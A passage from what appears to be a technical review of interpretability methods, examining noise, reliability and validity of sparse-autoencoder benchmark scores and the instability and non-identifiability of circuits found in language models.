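Sparse probing selects the k features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a classifier on those features alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 data sets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully. The autointerpretability score is the average score on the detection task across 1,000 of the SAE's features. RAVEL, the causal-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, gives separate scores for making the intended change and for preserving other facts.

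Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE keeps related concepts in separate features. A researcher trains one classifier per profession, sets the N features most important for one profession to zero, and measures the damage:

TPP = drop in accuracy for that profession − average drop for the others

If zeroing the "dentist" features lowers the accuracy of the dentist classifier by 0.30 and that of the other classifiers by 0.05, the score for that profession is 0.25. The final score is the average across professions.

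Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which can therefore rely on gender instead of profession. The researcher zeroes the N features most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.71 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the SCR is 0.20. Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting for both scores, although Karvonen and colleagues used N = 20 for their main results.

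### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same published SAE, which has about 65,000 features and was made for the language model Gemma-2-2B. All the variation between runs is therefore measurement noise. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
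|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
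| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column answers a practical question. If someone runs a test once on each of two SAEs, how far apart must the scores be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation? Each score has an error with variance σ². If the errors are unrelated, the difference between the scores has variance 2σ², and its standard deviation is √2 × σ. With σ known, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, so the 1.96 gives way to 2.776, the corresponding value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

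smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For autointerpretability this is 3.93 × 0.004, or 0.016. For TPP with N = 50 it is 0.083, almost as large as the score, and with N = 10 it is larger than the score.

Averaging S runs of each SAE changes the multiplier to t × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then 2.27 for three runs and 1.46 for five, so Chanin's approximate figures of 1.6 and 1.0 are too low.

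The small threshold for autointerpretability applies only to an SAE's average score, not to the scores of individual features, which van der Ben and colleagues found to be very unstable.

RAVEL's low noise has a different cause. Its two halves have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across runs. If their errors were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it has one of 0.001. When one half rises, the other must therefore fall by nearly the same amount. Each run probably makes a different trade-off between changing the intended fact and protecting the others, which the average hides.

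### Low noise without high reliability

The coefficient of variation compares noise with the average score, whereas reliability in the psychometric sense compares noise with the differences between SAEs. A score can therefore have a low coefficient of variation and still be unreliable. For example, adding 0.5 to every score would lower the coefficient without changing the reliability.

Chanin also ran the tests on a smaller SAE, with about 16,000 features, for the same layer of Gemma. The one-feature sae-probes score, one of the least noisy in the table, averaged 0.763 for both SAEs and so did not distinguish them. SCR with N = 10 had a much higher coefficient of variation, but it averaged 0.174 for the larger SAE and 0.287 for the smaller one, a gap of about 13 standard deviations.

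Two SAEs are too few to estimate reliability, but the two scores could differ widely in it. For example, if the true sae-probes scores in a group of SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.001, equal to the noise, the reliability of sae-probes would be 0.50. If the true SCR scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability of SCR would be about 0.97. High reliability would not show whether differences in SCR reflect differences in quality.

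### Separating SAEs during training

To test how well the scores separate SAEs, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma and scored them repeatedly during training. The four SAEs in the first group were deliberately different, with BatchTopK or Matryoshka designs and 50 or 100 active features per token. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation of a single SAE's score around its own trend. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4–6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8–4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for autointerpretability. SCR with N = 10 or 20 seemed to separate the SAEs fairly well, with a ratio of 3.5–3.9.

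However, each SAE in this group had only one random start, so the ratio can't separate a better design from a lucky start. This was possible in the second group, which had three random starts for each of four Matryoshka variants. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used.

| Score | Share of variance: variant | Random start | Fluctuation during training |
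|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Chanin counts a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference, because simulated noise exceeded that level in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of 34 scores passed, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. But the simulation treated the nine snapshots from one training run as independent, even though they share a random start.

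A stricter test treats each run as one observation. If the variants were equally good, the variance between averages of three runs would be about a third of the variance between single runs. For RAVEL, a third of 0.26 is 0.09, and the observed variance between averages, 0.25, is 2.9 times as large. A standard analysis of variance with four variants and three runs each requires a ratio of about 4.1 to conclude that the variants differ. RAVEL's ratio is below that threshold, while one-feature sae-probes exceeds it with a ratio of about 10.

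Some scores also fell during training. TPP with N = 50 or more declined for all four SAEs in the first group, and SCR with N = 10 declined for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin regards this as a red flag because training should improve an SAE. That assumption is safe for reconstruction but less safe for separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs separate concepts worse as the dictionary grows, perhaps because one concept splits across several features, and longer training might have a similar effect. The decline is suspicious, but data with known features are needed to tell whether the metric is flawed or the SAE got worse.

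### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created such data by adding up random directions at varying strengths. The method resembles the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, but the data set is larger and its features depend on one another. The data set has 16,384 true features in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 on at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees like "animal, dog, golden retriever", in which a feature can be on only if its parent is on, and at most one of a parent's children can be on at a time. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others, as some words are in real text.

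Because the true features are available, Chanin could grade SAEs directly in two ways. *Direction recovery* pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the best possible pairing. *Activity recovery* asks whether SAE features are active at the right times:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an SAE feature's activations that occur when the true feature is on, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences in which the SAE feature activates. With a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, F1 is 0.69.

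Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. RAVEL and autointerpretability need real text, so the audit does not test them this way. The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs.

| Score | Direction recovery | Activity recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single true features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
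| Sparse probing for combinations of true features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks direction recovery, especially for concepts such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both on". It tracks activity recovery less well because the classifier sets its own threshold and can ignore weak activations that occur at the wrong times. TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to direction recovery and tends to be higher for SAEs whose features are active at the wrong times. Chanin accepts a score that tracks either kind of recovery, but TPP with N = 500 fails because it tracks one kind and correlates at −0.49 with the other.

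SCR works moderately well with N = 10, but with N = 500 the better SAEs tend to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, or oracle, from the first 4,096 true features and their exact activity. Even with N = 10, this oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. One likely reason is that the oracle stores the unwanted concept in only one or two features. Zeroing ten then removes at least eight others, which may include information that the classifier needs. Zeroing ten would do less harm to an SAE that spreads the concept over ten features. If this is right, the oracle's rank should improve when N matches the number of features that hold the concept.

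### Negative controls

Chanin also tested the SAEs on true features beyond the 4,096 most common ones, which SAEs of that size were not expected to learn. Scores on these tasks should therefore have little to do with an SAE's quality. The correlations for sparse probing were fairly weak, at 0.19 for single features and −0.22 for combinations. But TPP scores had a correlation with direction recovery of 0.42 at N = 10 and 0.71 at N = 500, higher than for the common features.

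As a control on a real language model, Chanin damaged the 16,000-feature Gemma SAE in two ways. One version shuffled the directions, so each feature still activated at the usual times but added some other feature's direction to the reconstruction. The other used random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active features the same. The scores are averages over three runs on a reduced set of tasks.

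| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Autointerpretability | RAVEL | SCR, N = 10 | TPP, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling leaves the two probing scores and autointerpretability unchanged because none of them uses the directions. Chanin recommends all three for general use, but an SAE that is useless for editing a model would still get full marks on them. SCR, which Chanin advises against, does detect the damage. So a score that ranks working SAEs poorly can still be good at exposing a broken one.

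The TPP result is weaker than Chanin's description of a crash "well outside reseed noise". TPP dropped by 0.042 after shuffling. If the published margins of 0.029 and 0.008 are standard deviations, that drop is below the smallest reliable difference for three runs, which is about 0.048.

### Good correlation, little separation

Sparse probing can rank SAEs in roughly the right order but is nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single common features, while direction recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier doesn't need a close match, because a feature that only partly resembles the true one is still more active when the true one is on, and 16 such features together are enough to classify nearly every case correctly.

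A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not their spacing. If accuracy rose from 0.991 to 0.999 in exactly the order of direction recovery, the rank correlation would be 1. But if repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.003, as five-feature probing did on Gemma, the smallest reliable difference would be 0.012. The best and worst SAEs would differ by only 0.008, so one run of each could not reliably separate them.

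The same reasoning explains why a score that tracks recovery can show only a small gap between trained SAEs and frozen random baselines, such as the 0.029 that Korznikov and colleagues found for one-feature probing. On Gemma, an SAE with random weights already reaches 0.744 with five features, which leaves little room for trained SAEs to score higher. The 0.029 gap is also smaller than the 0.035 needed for a reliable single-run comparison. Karvonen and colleagues had noted that probing scores fall within a narrow range and don't separate designs well. The 113 data sets of sae-probes reduce noise, but the task is still easy. Rarer concepts, or a limit of one feature per concept, might spread the scores out more.

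### Agreement between rankings

If the scores all reflected one general quality, they should rank SAEs in a similar order. Chanin ranked the four SAEs in each group by every score with at least as much signal as noise, then averaged the rank correlations between pairs of scores. The average was 0.44 for the group of very different SAEs and 0.08 for the group of similar Matryoshka variants.

Noise alone could produce the 0.08, so it doesn't show that the scores measure different things. If two scores each ranked similar SAEs with a reliability of 0.20, their correlation would be at most 0.20 even if they measured the same quality. Individual disagreements between scores are even weaker evidence, because there are only four SAEs. Chanin highlights a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one feature and with ten, but 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four SAEs would give −0.4 or lower.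 The 0.44 is also hard to interpret, because many of the scores are the same test at different settings and share data and procedure.

Either way, someone choosing an SAE can probably expect a large difference in design to show up on several scores, while the winner among close variants depends heavily on which score and random start the researcher used.

### From artificial data to language models

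The validity results apply to language models only if real features resemble the artificial ones in relevant ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that they do, because SAEs trained on the artificial data behave like those trained on language models. On the artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recover features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, reconstruct best but recover features poorly. Ordinary classifiers trained on the full activations detect true features better than SAE features do, with an average F1 of 0.974 against at most about 0.88.

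These parallels are encouraging but partly circular. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better on language models comes from SAEBench, where they lead on scores including TPP and SCR, but the results on artificial data are evidence against those two scores.

Chanin ran a more direct test, training five new SAEs on each of three variants of the artificial data to see whether the correlations held. The table gives rank correlations with direction recovery among the trained SAEs.

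| Artificial data | Sparse probing, k = 16 | SCR, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (35 SAEs) | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| More variable feature strengths | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features half as frequent | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The small number of SAEs could explain why SCR's correlation changes from 0.90 to −0.10 and sparse probing's from 1.00 to 0.00. Random rankings of five SAEs produce a correlation of at least 0.90 or at most −0.90 about 8% of the time. Chanin treats SCR's change as a serious failure, too large to be noise from the choice of tasks, but attributes sparse probing's zero to an irregular relationship between recovery and sparsity in the variant where it occurred. TPP's failure may also be specific to the main version. When Chanin included the damaged SAEs and the oracle, TPP with N = 10 correlated with direction recovery at 0.18 on the main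 version but at 0.65–0.77 on the three variants.

The case against SCR and TPP is therefore strongest where different kinds of evidence agree. SCR with N = 500 falls during training on Gemma and has a clearly negative correlation across 35 artificial SAEs. TPP with N = 10 is too noisy for single-run comparisons on Gemma, regardless of what it measures. The case against SCR with N = 10 or 20 is weaker because its correlation on the main version was positive at both settings.

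No variant of the artificial data tests the assumption that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same point and describes an intermediate case, networks trained on board games, in which the researcher knows the board position but the network has learned its own way of representing it. SAEs on a chess network recovered the position with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for ordinary classifiers and 0.01 for SAEs on a random network. Researchers can also use such networks to check the scores themselves. In an early layer that held little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 once the researchers ignored pieces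 on their starting squares.

### The dispute over feature absorption

Chanin left out SAEBench's score for feature absorption because it tests for one specific fault. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by encoding the letter information in the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on that word, so its description becomes misleading.

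The original test for absorption checked whether the model's spelling answer depended on the substitute feature. In *SAEBench*, the post that announced the suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) say they replaced this test because removing the feature has no effect in later layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another word position. Their version measures how much of the "starts with S" direction the substitute feature supplies.

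In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak applied both kinds of test to capitalisation instead of spelling. The direction-based test flagged 12% of 130 words, compared with 3% for random directions. The test based on the model's answers flagged none of 727 words on Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. This second test was working, since it flagged 4.5% of words for spelling at the same layer of the larger model.

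Finding none in 273 cases is strong evidence that the true rate is low, probably below about 1%. The conclusion that the standard score over-reports is less secure, partly because the post didn't test the current score as SAEBench defines it. The post's direction-based test looks for one dominant substitute feature, whereas the 2025 version of SAEBench also counts absorption shared among several features. The two tests also measure different things. An SAE could store capitalisation in a misleading way even if the model never uses the substitute feature to answer questions about capital letters. The post presents the result as a disagreement on one property in one family of models, and describes plans to repeat the comparison with other SAE designs and a second property.

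## Circuits that change when the data are resampled

A circuit search program may return a different circuit when run on a new sample of prompts, so the explanation itself can vary. This differs from the noise Chanin measured in SAE scores, where the SAE stayed the same and only its scores varied.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers usually start by pairing a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, with a corrupted prompt that has other names in the same places. In activation patching, they run the model on the clean prompt but replace the signal one component sends to another with the signal it sent on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" then falls sharply, the connection between those two components, called an edge, matters.

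GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 32,491 edges, and exact patching tests each one separately on every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the preference. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, so EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The program then averages each edge's scores over all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

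To score the resulting circuit, researchers run the clean prompt again with every edge outside the circuit fixed at its corrupted value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the usual formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference on clean prompt − preference on corrupted prompt) / (full model's preference on clean prompt − preference on corrupted prompt)

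A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect. A simpler score, circuit error, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

The faithfulness ratio is unstable when its denominator is small. If the full model's preference changes by only 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts usually arose in this way. Small denominators can also distort averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much an unchanged circuit's score can differ when only the test prompts are resampled. The estimate was 3 to 8 percentage points for sequence-completion tasks, but about 122 points for a task variant on which an empty circuit scored almost as well as the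 full model.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a model has only three components, A, B and C. Each takes the prompt as input and contributes directly to the preference for "Mary". On the clean prompt, A and B each add 2 and C subtracts 2. On the corrupted prompt, all three contribute nothing.

| Circuit | Preference for "Mary" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (full model) | 2 | 1 |
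| A only | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 |

As in the earlier network that copied its input to two components, A or B alone is enough for a perfect score. The two circuits may follow different rules. A might copy the name that occurs once, and B might copy the first name in the sentence. If every test sentence mentions Mary first, both rules give "Mary". They would give different answers for a sentence that starts "When John and Mary went to the shop".

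According to a theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), two sets of edges that barely overlap both preserve the model's accuracy if they contribute nearly the same amount to the output and the model scores its answers far enough above the alternatives. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists and doesn't establish how common these pairs are in trained models.

### Resampling the prompts

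Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits from EAP and its variants change. They used GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that model. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. They varied:

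- the sample, by bootstrap: they drew prompts at random from the original data set, with replacement, to make 100 new data sets, and ran the whole search on each
- the data set, with fresh prompts from the same generator
- the wording of the prompts
- the corruption, by adding random noise of different strengths to the input
- the method, including the version of EAP, the way of averaging scores and the replacement values.

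They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges have an index of 0.33, and they need to share 89% to reach 0.80.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh prompts | Overlap, rewording | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh prompts |
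|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Mary and John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Mary and John, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
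| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The average overlap was 0.56 under bootstrap, 0.79 with fresh prompts and 0.80 with rewording, but the rewording average excludes the agreement task. On the five combinations with all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between bootstrap and the other two tests is wider there. Circuit error was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 across bootstrap samples.

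Circuits found on bootstrap samples differ more than circuits found on fresh data sets, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh data. The two original data sources probably differ in something else, such as size or variety. Resampling did not cause the high average error under bootstrap (0.44), which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. On the original data, the same search on Llama-Instruct had errors of 0.20, 0.69 and 0.75 for the three tasks, almost exactly the bootstrap figures.

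Changing the method could alter a circuit even more. For the greater-than task on Llama-Instruct, one version of the search returned 10 edges, only 3 of which were in the 28-edge circuit that Méloux and colleagues used as a reference. The choice of edges is still far from random. Across 330 circuits for the same task on GPT-2, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and the most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits.

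Some of these circuits had practically the same error despite sharing few edges, but this is weaker evidence that they explain the model equally well than it seems. On the Mary-and-John task, five versions of the search on Llama-Instruct returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Every one had an error of 0.69, meaning it disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so it explained very little. Perhaps none of these circuits passes on much of the signal, and they all behave like an empty circuit. Scoring an empty circuit would provide the missing null model.

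#### What to report

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers run at least 100 bootstrap resamples and report the average overlap between circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the type and strength of the corruption.

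Only one of the eight combinations in the table, GPT-2 on agreement, passes the 0.8 test under bootstrap, and its circuit has a single edge. The threshold is also strict for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 0.75 and fail. A list of how often each edge appears would be more informative, because it would show whether a core of edges stays stable while weaker ones vary.

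### What more data can settle

Instability can come from too few prompts or from real ambiguity about which circuit is right. Méloux and colleagues caution that their results do not prove the second. The invented model shows how ambiguity could remain even with every possible prompt. Suppose that, averaged over all of them, A adds 2.1, B adds 2.0 and C subtracts 2.05, for a full preference of 2.05. A alone then reproduces 102% of the preference and B alone 98%, so each misses by 2.4%.

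Suppose the contributions of A and B vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. That is about half their average, a ratio typical of the exact edge effects that Méloux and colleagues measured on GPT-2. A program that keeps only the component with the highest average will choose A about 76% of the time with 100 prompts and about 99% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 prompts it would pass almost any test of consistency, even though B is exactly as faithful as A. If the two averages were equal, the program would choose each component half the time, however much data it had, unless it broke ties alphabetically. It would then return A every time because of its tie-breaking rule, whether or not the model relies on A rather than B.

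Estimating each edge's effect more accurately can reduce the variation in circuits that comes from sampling. EAP-IG averages gradients as if an activation moved in equal steps between the corrupted and the clean input. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves. They ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits from their method overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

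Better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups on GPT-2 small. Circuits for single prompts overlapped heavily within each group and almost not at all between groups. An average over both groups will stabilize as the number of prompts grows, but the resulting circuit may be one that the model uses for neither group. Méloux and colleagues found much less disagreement after rewording, possibly because they compared circuits averaged over whole data sets.

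### When several explanations fit perfectly

*Non-identifiability* means that even unlimited data could not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

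They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. A match counted as perfect if swapping values inside the network always had the same effect as swapping them in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one either.

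XOR has only four input combinations, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. Harder tasks might rule out more wrong explanations, and networks that had to compute several gates at once did have fewer valid ones. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

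A higher faithfulness score doesn't reliably indicate a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same search method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out prompts.

Any circuit that works may be enough to predict or steer a model, but a claim that the model finds the name that occurs once needs evidence that it isn't finding the first name instead.

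### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits with different edges might carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a Pythia model is given a sequence like A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between. Edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

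In small networks trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure, so their tests could detect real differences. Low overlap alone is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms. They also warn that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, not just the selected edges. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

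These circuits had a common core, unlike "A only" and "B only" in the invented model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small after varying the search method, the replacement values and other defensible choices. The circuits agreed with each other more than random circuits of the same size, but their functions agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.015). Whether different circuits are interchangeable may depend on what caused the differences.

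Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a definition for the higher level. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test this without writing down an interpretation, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If q is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer,

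congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

When the two models are indistinguishable, q is 0.5 and congruity is 1. When a model's own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the numbers and 0.01 between those and two that count them. On the Mary-and-John task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

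This supports the idea that circuits can differ in detail and still share an algorithm, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a circuit. The variants for the Mary-and-John task relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. In the invented model, someone who started from "A only" would feel free to alter B, and someone who started from "B only" would feel free to alter A. Whether two circuits are equivalent also depends on the level of description. A and B are equivalent as "something that copies a name", but not as rules for choosing which name. At the coarsest level, where the whole model is a single step, any two models with the same outputs are equivalent.

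### From one trained model to another

Resampling prompts shows how a circuit varies within one trained model, but not whether a model trained from a different random start would have the same circuit. Answering that question requires a sample of models, and a study of GPT-2 small includes only one.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways a finding might carry over from one model to another. Components in the two models could perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights. Trott examined nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, looking for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four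 sizes, but their positions varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Comparing lists of heads by position would therefore make these models look more different than they are. The study shows a shared attention pattern but does not establish a shared circuit, because Trott defined the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the output.

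### What statistical guarantees cover

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an intervention score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and puts confidence limits on it. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, the standard bound is

margin of error = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, about 740 tests give a margin of 0.05. This guarantee fails if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are wider at first but remain valid however often someone looks.

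Asiaee applied the method to five circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads. The score was recovery, the share of the clean behaviour that returns when the circuit's activations from the clean prompt are copied into the corrupted run. All five circuits passed the test for an average recovery of at least 0.90, and none needed more than 118 prompts. The result shows that each circuit recovers most of the behaviour, but not which circuit describes the mechanism. Asiaee calls this the difference between estimation and identification.

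The recovery score is also capped at 1. In the invented model, "A and B" doubles the preference for "Mary" but would get the same perfect score as A alone or B alone, so no number of extra tests would distinguish the three.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the data set. The alphabetical program would also meet this guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. The proof rules out failures between the tested points, but two different circuits could both meet its condition.

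A margin of error, however narrow, applies only to the stated population of interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee halved a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network still matched the original when some of its units took their values from another image. The network produced by the best method matched the original in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

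## Stress tests of explanations

Resampling prompts shows how much explanations vary by chance, whereas a stress test checks whether they respond as they should to a deliberate change. For example, adding noise too faint to affect the network should leave an explanation unchanged, while replacing the grass behind a dog should alter it if the network relied on the grass.

### Robust or merely insensitive

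Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a separate score for each kind of change. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation Φ when the input x moves by no more than a small distance r:

sensitivity = maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Infidelity measures how badly the explanation predicts the effect of a substantial change I on the output f:

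infidelity = average of [I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Lower scores are better on both measures. An explanation that has the same numbers for every input has a sensitivity of zero, which is a perfect score.

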